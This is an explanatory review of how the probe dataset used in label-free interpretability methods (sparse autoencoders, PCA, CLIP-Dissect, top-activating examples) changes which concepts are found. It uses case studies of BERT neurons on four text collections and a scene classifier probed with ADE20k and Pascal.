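# How the choice of probe dataset shapes which concepts label-free methods find in neural networks

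## How label-free methods find concepts, and where the probe dataset enters

One of the main tasks of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, is to find out which concepts a network represents. A concept is any property that an input may or may not have, such as a photograph showing a dog or a message asking for medical advice. Label-free methods look for concepts without asking people to mark which inputs contain them. A researcher runs a collection of inputs, called the probe dataset, through a trained network, records the numbers the network computes along the way, and looks for structure in those numbers. The numbers depend on the inputs as well as the network, so two researchers who study the same network with different probe datasets can find different concepts.

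### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights that it acquired in training, and passes on a new set of numbers. These are the layer's activations for that input. A layer with 512 units produces 512 of them, which together form a vector, and a neuron is a single coordinate of that vector. (In an image network "neuron" usually means a channel, which has a value for each region of the picture. Researchers commonly average these values into one number.)

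The simplest way for a network to represent a concept would be with a single neuron whose activation is high when the concept is present and near zero otherwise. Some neurons behave this way, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

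For this reason much recent work looks for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, say a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 300 and a negative amount of neuron 41. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that direction on the input in question. Only a few of the f's are above zero for any one input. Because so few are active together, a layer can hold more concept directions than it has neurons, an arrangement that researchers call superposition.

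It is doubtful that every concept takes this form. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions from the strong claim that all do. They cite considerable support for the weak claim and evidence against the strong one in some models. Activations can also contain information about a concept that does not affect the network's output. To show that the network relies on a direction, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction and checking whether the output changes.

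### Three families of method

The simplest approach is to look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The researcher runs the whole probe dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by the neuron's activation, and looks for what the top ten or twenty have in common. If they are all photographs of dogs, the researcher hypothesizes that the neuron responds to dogs. A language model can examine the inputs instead of a person, and the same procedure works for any direction in the network's activation space.

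The examples that most strongly activate a neuron or direction can also easily mislead. Sharkey and colleagues note that even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible explanations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept in their top examples and reveal the others only at lower activations. They therefore had a rater score neurons and learned directions on examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it.

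Another method, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), matches a neuron's responses to an open vocabulary. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to turn both into vectors that lie close together when the text fits the image. CLIP first scores every probe image against every entry in a word list, typically the 20,000 most common English words. The researcher then records the neuron's average activation on each image. The neuron's label is the word whose scores across the images best match these activations, by a measure that gives most weight to the images on which the neuron is highly active. The images need no labels and can come from any public collection. Labelling every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, took four minutes.

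Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this kind of procedure into one line. With f for the neuron, c for a candidate concept and D for the probe dataset, the label is

ĉ = the concept c that maximises sim(f, c; D)

where sim is whatever measure of similarity the method uses. The dataset sits inside the formula, although, as Yan and colleagues remark, its influence often goes unexamined.

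Top-activating inputs and vocabulary matching both start from a given neuron or direction, whereas factorisation methods learn the directions from the activations. The researcher stacks the activation vectors of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, then looks for a matrix V of directions and a matrix U giving the amount of each direction in each input, so that UVᵀ is as close as possible to A in squared error. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several well-known techniques fit this template, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise treats most label-free methods as one factorisation under different constraints. K-means clustering allows each input exactly one direction, the centre of its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires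 directions at right angles to one another and picks those along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, so concepts can add up but not cancel. Researchers usually apply these methods to one class of an image classifier at a time. Fel and colleagues obtained concepts such as foam, latte art and the handle of the cup for the class "espresso".

The most popular factorisation method for language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z with one entry per latent, where a latent is one item in the SAE's dictionary of directions. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its entry in z, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the probe dataset:

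loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity term, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, weighted by the number λ. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero, so fewer latents represent each input. Some versions drop the sparsity term and keep only the K largest entries (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

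A trained latent is a direction without a name. Peng and colleagues describe the usual way to name it. A language model receives texts on which the latent is highly active and texts on which it is not, and proposes the concept that the first group shares. To check the proposal, a model marks which texts in a set contain that concept, and the researcher compares the marks with the latent's activations.

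In labelled methods, people choose a list of concepts and mark which inputs contain each one. The researcher then looks for the neuron or direction that best predicts those labels. This suits testing a known concept, but *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) points out that it excludes concepts that were not obvious to the labellers.

### Where the probe dataset enters

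The probe dataset affects the result at three points. First, it limits which concepts can appear at all. If no input contains a concept, its direction stays inactive and a factorisation cannot find it. A concept that every input contains can be just as hard to detect. Fel and colleagues give the example of PCA on photographs of dogs, which may miss a direction for "dog head" because every photograph contains a dog's head and the activations do not vary along that direction. Two concepts that always occur together can also merge into one, because the activations then vary only along the sum of their directions.

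Peng and colleagues list sample concepts from SAEs trained on three kinds of text. News headlines gave protests, climate change and cats. Speeches in the US Congress gave the debt ceiling, postal reform and North Dakota. A general collection of text gave the Byzantine Empire, the symptoms of meningitis and numbers between 10 and 20. The lists come from two research groups with different underlying models, so they illustrate the dataset's effect but don't measure it. Vocabulary matching is a partial exception because its word list does not come from the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng report that their method can detect concepts that appear in none of those images.

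The dataset also determines how heavily each concept counts in the objective. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work this out for SAEs. They assume that each latent serves a single concept and that different concepts lie at right angles. The loss on one input is then the sum of the losses for the concepts that it contains, and averaging over the dataset gives

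expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here pᵢ is the base rate of concept i, the share of inputs that contain it, and Lᵢ is the loss on that concept when it occurs. In the simplest case, Lᵢ is 1 if the concept has no latent and λ if it has one. Giving concept i a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). This reduction depends on how common the concept is in the probe dataset, not on how much the network relies on it, so an SAE with too few latents for every concept will cover the most frequent ones first. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real activations violate their assumptions, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

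Finally, researchers use examples from the probe dataset to name and rank what they have found. If a neuron responds equally strongly to two concepts, and one is ten times as common as the other in the dataset, about eighteen of the neuron's twenty top-activating inputs will show the common concept. A reader will probably name the neuron after that concept. If the proportions were reversed, the neuron would probably get the other name, although no weight in the network had changed. Rankings also depend on the dataset. In the methods that Fel and colleagues review, a second step scores each concept by its influence on the classifier's output for a given set of images, so the ranking holds for that set. A researcher may also train an SAE on one dataset and name its latents using another, in which case both datasets affect the result.

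### One network, two rankings

A small calculation shows how much the base rates can matter. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations. Each concept has a direction and a probability of occurring, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts that occur, each multiplied by a strength, plus a constant. The benchmark has 16,384 concepts with base probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, along with correlations and hierarchies among them. The calculation here needs only two independent concepts at right angles, each with a fixed strength.

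Take a concept with base rate p that adds an amount a along its direction whenever it is present. The average along that direction is pa, and the average of the square is pa². The variance is the second minus the square of the first:

variance = pa² − (pa)² = p(1 − p)a²

Because the concepts are independent and their directions are perpendicular, PCA recovers exactly these directions if their variances differ, and orders them by variance. Suppose concept A has strength 2 and concept B has strength 3, and we run the network on two probe datasets.

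| Probe dataset | Base rate of A | Variance along A | Base rate of B | Variance along B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 | A |
| Two | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 1.89 | B |

A researcher who keeps only the leading direction finds A with the first dataset and B with the second. The network's directions and their strengths, 2 and 3, are the same in both cases, and only the base rates differ. If the base rates were equal, B would always lead by a ratio of 9 to 4.

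The quantity p(1 − p)a² applies to SAEs as well as PCA. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, the lowest squared error it can reach is p(1 − p)a², which it gets by adding the concept's average to its constant term. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at a base rate of one half and falls to zero at base rates of 0 and 1, which explains both the dog heads and the concepts that never occur. For rare concepts, the factor is nearly p, the weight in Michaud and colleagues' formula.

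When the two variances are equal, the concept directions satisfy PCA's criterion no better than any other perpendicular pair in the same plane, so a slight change in the data can greatly change the directions PCA returns. This may partly explain PCA's poor stability when Fel and colleagues extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of 1,000 images of a class. Across three image networks, PCA scored 0.38 to 0.43 on their stability measure, where lower is more stable, against 0.14 to 0.17 for non-negative factorisation and 0.04 to 0.08 for K-means. Those subsets all came from the same pool of images, so their base rates can have differed only slightly. Base rates can differ much more between datasets from different sources.

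### Whether a concept is there, and whether the data reveal it

A list of concepts from a label-free method may suggest conclusions about what is in the network or about what the probe dataset brings out, but these conclusions need separate evidence. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain why formally. They treat the distribution of activations, P, as the result of two unknowns: a distribution of concepts, Q, and a rule, K, that turns concepts into activations. Roughly, the probe dataset supplies Q and the network supplies K. A label-free method observes only P, and different pairs of Q and K can produce the same P.

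In their smallest example, an activation takes one of two values, u and v, each half of the time. Two accounts fit this perfectly. In the first, there are two equally common concepts, one that always gives u and one that always gives v. In the second, one concept has a base rate of three quarters and gives u two times in three and v otherwise, while a rarer concept always gives v. An activation of v identifies the concept under the first account but leaves the two concepts equally likely under the second. More data from the same source cannot settle which account is right. Only further assumptions can, and each method relies on its own, such as the sparsity that an SAE imposes.

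A reasonable search can miss a concept that the network represents. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, in the training data of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. When they checked the top twenty examples for each neuron, only one neuron had any Arabic, in one of its twenty examples. In an SAE on the same layer, 81% of the tokens that activated one latent were Arabic script. When they removed that latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, so the model was using it. Someone who looked only at the neurons' top examples from this mix of text would have concluded that the model represented almost nothing about Arabic. A probe dataset of only Arabic text would have led to the opposite mistake, because every neuron's top examples would be Arabic, even for neurons that respond mostly to other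 things.

The method can also return structure that is in the data but matters little to the network. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) suspected that standard SAEs do this, because their loss rewards reproducing activations whether or not later layers depend on them. They trained a different kind of SAE on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to preserve the network's output probabilities when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. For about the same drop in predictive accuracy, the new SAE needed 28 active latents per token, compared with 69 for the standard one. Much of what the standard SAE described therefore made little difference to the output.

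That brings the learned directions closer to what the network uses, but they still depend on the inputs. Braun and colleagues define a direction as functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, and their loss is also an average over a collection of text. A concept that never occurs in that text adds nothing to the average, even if the network would rely on it for other inputs.

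## The neurons of BERT read on four text collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and changed only the text they ran through it. They interpreted each neuron from the sentences that activated it most in one text collection. When they repeated the search in another collection, the same neuron often seemed to represent something else.

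Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. On questions from the website Quora, its top-activating sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. These sentences alone would probably suggest that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps questions of the form "what is the meaning of". On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences reported events and opened with a date, such as 15 September 1940. On novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list is consistent enough to suggest a concept that the neuron detects, but the three concepts have no obvious connection.

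BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and the collection from which these novels came. Two of the three conflicting readings are therefore based on the kind of text that BERT learned from, so distribution mismatch cannot fully explain the conflict.

### The design and the counts

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. BERT places a marker token at the start of every input, and researchers commonly use the last layer's vector for that token as an embedding, or summary, of the whole sentence. The vector has 768 coordinates, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each one as a neuron. They also drew random directions, which mix all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions, and sorted the sentences along them as they did along individual neurons.

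Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators judging each set. A set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been selected. Any shared property counted as a pattern, such as a common topic or sentence length. The table gives the number of sets in which both annotators found at least one pattern.

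| Collection | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All four | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

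The patterns in the top-activating sets also covered more of the ten sentences, averaging 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in the random sets where annotators saw a pattern.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the study reports no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91% for the neurons, 66% to 91% for the random directions and 5% to 31% for the random sentences. The gap between sorted and unsorted sentences is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The similarity between neurons and random directions is less certain, since the counts are consistent with a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points either way.

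The collection also affected whether annotators found a pattern at all. Across neurons and random directions, both annotators saw a pattern in 42 of 46 sets from Quora and Wikipedia but in only 5 of 12 sets from novels.

Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging descriptions with the same meaning. Reading 25 neurons on all four collections would take 100 sets, but the published results list 25 sets, and a single set can contain more than one pattern. The average therefore roughly indicates how much a neuron's apparent meaning varies, but doesn't measure how often two collections give conflicting answers.

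### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the collections occupy separate regions of the embedding space. A linear classifier given only the embeddings could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The highest-scoring Quora questions and Wikipedia passages can therefore lie far apart even when their activations are similar.

That explains why the pattern changes between collections. To explain why there is a pattern at all, they point to local coherence, the tendency of sentences with nearby embeddings to resemble each other. The sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to include groups of neighbours, which share a topic or a form.

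A small example shows how the two causes combine. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. The Quora questions cluster around songs at (3, 4) and mathematics at (1, 5), and the Wikipedia passages around dated events at (3, −4) and census figures at (1, −5). Sorting by the first coordinate puts songs on top for Quora and dated events on top for Wikipedia, both with an activation of 3. A second, arbitrary direction is −0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. Mathematics scores 3.4 on it and songs 1.4, while census figures score −4.6 and dated events −5.0, so the top sentences are about mathematics for Quora and census figures for Wikipedia. All four lists have a clear topic, but neither direction represents any one of those topics.

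To test for local coherence in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found each top sentence's ten nearest neighbours in the full embedding space. They then compared the sentence's closeness to those neighbours with its closeness to the other top sentences. If a neuron's top sentences are one another's neighbours, the two sets of measurements should match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). The difference was not significant at the 5% level within either of the Wikipedia collections. They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local coherence. The scores show that it plays a part, but both are so close to zero that "mainly" seems too strong.

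Unusual sentences add to the effect, because a sentence far from all the others can score highly in many directions at once. Among the Quora questions, the most distant 1% filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. Like the song questions for neuron 221, it contains a title in doubled quotation marks, so the song-title reading may come partly from a few odd sentences. But these outliers can't be the main cause, because the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

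The remaining cause is the annotators. The six annotators differed in how many patterns they reported per direction, from 0.56 to 1.6 on average. On 38% of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not. People differ in how readily they find patterns, and asking them what a set of examples has in common encourages them to find one.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

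If one direction can suggest several unrelated concepts, it is natural to ask whether BERT's embeddings contain any concept directions that hold in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point in the embedding space, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only within the region that one collection occupies. Elsewhere, moving the same way has no such effect.
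- A local concept has no direction. Sentences with the concept sit close together in a cluster, but there is no line along which they become steadily more common.

A top-ten list can't distinguish these cases, since all three can produce ten similar sentences. The researchers therefore counted words across the whole range of activation. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups from lowest to highest, and counted how often each token occurred in each group. They called a token monotonic for that neuron if its count rose at every step or fell at every step. For example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer in Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rises. They tested 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every collection, which makes about 700,000 neuron–token pairs across BERT's 768 neurons.

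Within a single collection, 22.7% to 29.6% of pairs were monotonic. The share of pairs that were monotonic in every one fell to 7.4% to 10.9% for any two collections, 3.0% to 4.2% for any three, and 1.9% for all four.

Some of these results would occur by chance. Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. If every order were equally likely, the chance of a monotonic result in one collection would be

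2/5! = 2/120 = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%.

This is close to the 1.9% observed in all four collections, but the two numbers answer different questions. The chance of being monotonic in four independent collections is

(1/60)⁴ = 1/12,960,000.

At that rate, chance would be expected to produce about 0.05 such pairs among the 700,000. The observed 1.9% comes to more than 13,000.

That baseline may be too easy to beat. Common words have less noisy counts than rare ones, so they might look monotonic in every collection even if their trends were unrelated. The direction of the trends allows a stricter check, because a global concept has to change the same way in every collection. If the directions were unrelated, all four would agree in 2 cases out of 16, or 12.5%. In the published counts, 1.9% of pairs are monotonic in all four collections. Pairs that rise in all four make up 0.8% and pairs that fall in all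 four make up 0.8%, so the directions agree in about 84% of the monotonic cases. Some global directions therefore exist in BERT's embeddings.

However, only 6% to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in any given collection are monotonic in all four. The tokens with consistent trends along the most neurons are mostly grammatical. The quotation mark comes first, with 125 neurons, followed by "can", "is", "are", "was" and "that". This suggests that the consistent directions represent features of style and grammar more than subjects such as songs or military history.

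Even a real global concept can be hard to see in the top examples. A sentence has many properties, so the ten highest-scoring sentences may share something more noticeable than the concept that raised their activations. A direction can also combine several global concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten, where the top ten sentences might include one for each concept and a reader would see no pattern.

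### Why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons

A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given neuron, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, and there is no reason to expect training to favour it. Yet annotators found patterns along random directions as often as along neurons.

Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's representation space, so sorting them along almost any direction puts similar sentences at the end. The collections lie apart, so the sentences at the end differ between collections. This geometry explains why a neuron appears to represent a concept and why that concept changes with the collection. Sharkey and colleagues warn that arbitrary directions often yield plausible explanations, as one would expect from this layout. BERT may well spread its concepts over many directions, with no special status for single neurons, but that alone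 doesn't explain why the apparent concept changes.

Comparing neurons with random sentences shows only that sorting by activation groups similar sentences. Many neurons look meaningful in that comparison, because annotators saw patterns in random sentences only 14% of the time. Showing that a particular neuron is special requires comparing it with random directions, and in this study the neurons had no advantage over them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a related comparison for SAEs on networks with randomised weights.

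The result might differ for other kinds of neuron. The neurons in this study are coordinates of a layer's output vector. Each layer also contains feed-forward neurons, which each pass their activation through a non-linear function before affecting the rest of the network. That step gives each feed-forward neuron an individual role, so there is more reason to expect these neurons to stand out from random directions.

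### A broader collection or a narrower class of neurons

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) give two reasons why their work on the language models GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the illusion. First, they study next-token neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that each promote one particular token as the model's next word. Second, they draw their examples from a deliberately varied collection.

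They find next-token neurons from the network's weights. Each token t in the vocabulary has a vector e, and each neuron has a vector w of output weights, which determines what the neuron adds to the model's running computation when it is active. The neuron's score is

s = the largest value of w · e over all tokens t.

A high score means that the neuron pushes the model towards one token, such as "only" or "together". For GPT-2 Large, they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers. The calculation involves no inputs, so the association between neuron and token can't change with the probe dataset. This is probably the stronger of their two reasons, but it applies only to neurons with such an association and doesn't show which contexts activate them.

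To study those contexts, Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large collection with separate parts for code, books, academic writing and other kinds of text. They took the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most. In the 50 sets of top prompts for which they give counts, every set contained prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, and most contained prompts from four or more. A pattern that appears across several kinds of text is less likely to be a quirk of one source, which is a reason to expect stable readings. However, they did not measure that stability by reading the same neuron separately on each part. They also accept that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

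The BERT results suggest that this could happen often. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of collections and found that the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection scored higher than all ten from the other. If a researcher pooled the two collections in one of those cases, the new top ten would come entirely from one of them, and the researcher would see one consistent reading and miss the conflicting one. A varied collection is therefore more useful if researchers keep its parts separate and list the top examples for each.

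Another reply is that the several readings may be parts of one broader concept. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that many seemingly polysemantic neurons generalise across related patterns. Neuron 221 could be one of these, perhaps responding to names, since all nine sentences printed in the BERT paper mention a person, band or organisation by name. But it is easy to find a common property in nine sentences after seeing them, and names are frequent in all of these sources. The hypothesis would have to predict the neuron's activations on new text, including on sentences that contain names but leave it inactive. It would also have to account for the random directions, which show the same behaviour without being units of the network.

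Studies of newer language models still find neurons with mixed responses, as studies of image networks long have. *DUNE* (2026) examines neurons in a small version of Google's Gemma 3. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. On a collection of mathematics papers, the first would look like a detector for notation. This neuron scored 0.93 on an automated test of how well a description fits, the highest score of the three neurons the paper illustrates. A neuron can therefore score high and still respond to more than one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) likewise finds several well-separated groups of text among the inputs that activate a single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

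### Testing an interpretation on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running interpretability experiments on more than one dataset. This matters most when someone plans to act on an interpretation. For example, researchers have tried to reduce bias in language models by finding a direction for a concept such as gender and removing it from the embeddings. If the direction represents that concept only on the collection where they found it, removing it could have unintended effects on other text.

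The same problem arises with SAE latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) observes that the interpretation of a latent depends in practice on a set of examples, not on the latent's vector. Testing a description on other text can reveal that it fits only the original examples. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such a test cannot show that the model uses the latent's direction.

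*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to the BERT study, applies this advice to SAE latents. The researchers trained SAEs on text embeddings using CURE, a collection of clinical questions and passages from biomedical literature. A language model described each latent from the five passages and five questions that activated it most, plus two passages on which it was inactive. The same model then used only the description to estimate how likely the latent was to be active on a new text. The researchers correlated these estimates with whether the latent was actually active, counting it as active if it was among the 20 strongest on that text.

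They scored each description on unused CURE texts and then, without rewriting it, on five other medical collections. They did the same for the original coordinates of the embeddings, which correspond to the neurons in the BERT study. The table gives the correlations for one of their three embedding models. A correlation of 0 would mean the description has no predictive value.

| Collection | SAE latents | Original coordinates |
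|---|---|---|
| CURE (source of the descriptions) | 0.440 | 0.210 |
| Medical articles | 0.334 | 0.202 |
| Bioinformatics questions | 0.290 | 0.110 |
| Medical science questions | 0.286 | 0.086 |
| Nutrition questions | 0.257 | 0.149 |
| Biology questions | 0.226 | 0.052 |

SAE latents were easier to describe than neurons on every collection, and their descriptions remained somewhat useful on all five new ones. One latent was described on CURE as responding to bone tissue and bone regeneration, and its top example among the medical science texts was a passage about bone cells and bone mass, while neuron 221 showed no similar consistency between collections.

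The descriptions were nevertheless considerably less accurate on the five new collections. On average, the correlation there was 63% of its value on CURE for SAE latents and 57% for the original coordinates. The SAE descriptions were more accurate on CURE, but the proportion of accuracy they lost on the new collections was not much smaller. All six collections are medical, so they differ less from one another than Quora questions do from novels. Part of the loss may come from the model that made the predictions, which could be worse at judging some collections, although two other models also did worse on the new collections than on CURE.

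Similarity of source did not reliably predict which descriptions would work well on another collection. Descriptions from CURE worked better on the bioinformatics and medical science collections than on the nutrition collection, even though the nutrition collection consists mostly of research documents from the same kind of literature as CURE. The other two collections pair questions from the StackExchange websites with web pages and Wikipedia articles.

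## A scene classifier explained with two image collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one image classifier with three methods, running each once on the ADE20k image collection and once on Pascal. The two sets of explanations often disagreed, much as BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning when the text changed.

All three methods rely on human concept labels, so none is label-free. The experiment is useful here because only the probe dataset changes, while the network and method stay the same. However, each collection has its own labels, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels rather than the images.

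The classifier is a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. The two probe datasets are ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. People have marked objects and their parts in both. The two datasets differ in the style of their photographs. ADE20k's bedroom pictures show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else.

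### Scenes explained by the objects in them

The simplest of the three methods fits a regression for each scene class, which predicts the network's answer from the labelled objects:

score of the class = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

Each y is 1 if the image contains that concept and 0 if it doesn't, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. The concepts with the largest remaining weights form the explanation.

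| Scene class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
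| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Ramaswamy and colleagues give the explanations for ten randomly chosen classes. For eight of them, the two lists share at least one concept, often the most obvious one, such as the bed in a bedroom. The lists for the other two, hockey arena and legislative chamber, share no concepts.

Missing labels can explain only part of this. Pascal also has a label for grandstands, which the regression uses to explain car showrooms, so it could have used that label for the hockey arena too. Pascal probably contains few images that the network classifies as hockey arenas, in which case those few would determine the weights. The penalty can also make the lists unstable. If two concepts nearly always occur together, either one predicts the class almost as well as both, and the penalty tends to keep only one. A small change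 in the images can change which one it keeps.

A large weight doesn't show that the network relies on the concept. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images (roughly 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k's (roughly 100). If many of Pascal's dogs are standing in fields, the label "dog" will help predict the network's answer "corn field" even if the dog has no effect on the network.

### Network Dissection and neuron 239

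The second method labels individual neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, first find the activation level that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all the images. They mark the regions above that level and compare them with the outlines that people drew around each concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both the marked regions and the concept's outlines ÷ area inside either

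The intersection and union areas are both totals over the whole collection. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label with the highest score. In a test on an earlier network, human raters agreed that these labels described 71% of the interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

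Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two collections' labels for 123 neurons in the layer before the classifier's output, all of which scored above 0.04 on both collections. The main text reports very different labels for 60 of them (49%), and the appendix reports 69 (56%). The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but deciding which labels are very different takes some judgement. The 69 pairs include car and bus, sea and boat, and desk and television monitor, which are similar things or often appear together. Other pairs have no obvious connection, such as neuron 239's pool table on ADE20k and horse on Pascal.

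Polysemantic neurons could produce this result. If neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, each collection might simply reveal the concept that is more common in it. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both labels on both collections. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) lists the scores for all 69 neurons, including these six:

| Neuron | ADE20k label | Its IoU on ADE20k | Its IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | Its IoU on ADE20k | Its IoU on Pascal |
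|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 337 | water | 0.072 | 0.053 | boat | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | 0.000 | bicycle | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | television monitor | 0.000 | 0.086 |

Only 7 of the 69 neurons, including numbers 337 and 383, passed the threshold for both labels on the same collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are not the cause.

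This check could easily miss polysemantic neurons, though. The marked regions always cover about 0.5% of the total area, and the IoU can't be higher than the smaller area divided by the larger one. To reach 0.04, a concept therefore has to cover at least 0.04 × 0.5% = 0.02% of the area, and at most 0.5% ÷ 0.04 = 12.5%. (These limits are approximate because the method leaves out some images when it adds up the areas.) Seven of the neurons are labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, but none of them scores above 0.006 for pool tables on Pascal. Pascal may have too few pool tables for any neuron to reach 0.04, and in that case we can't tell from neuron 239's score of zero how it responds to them.

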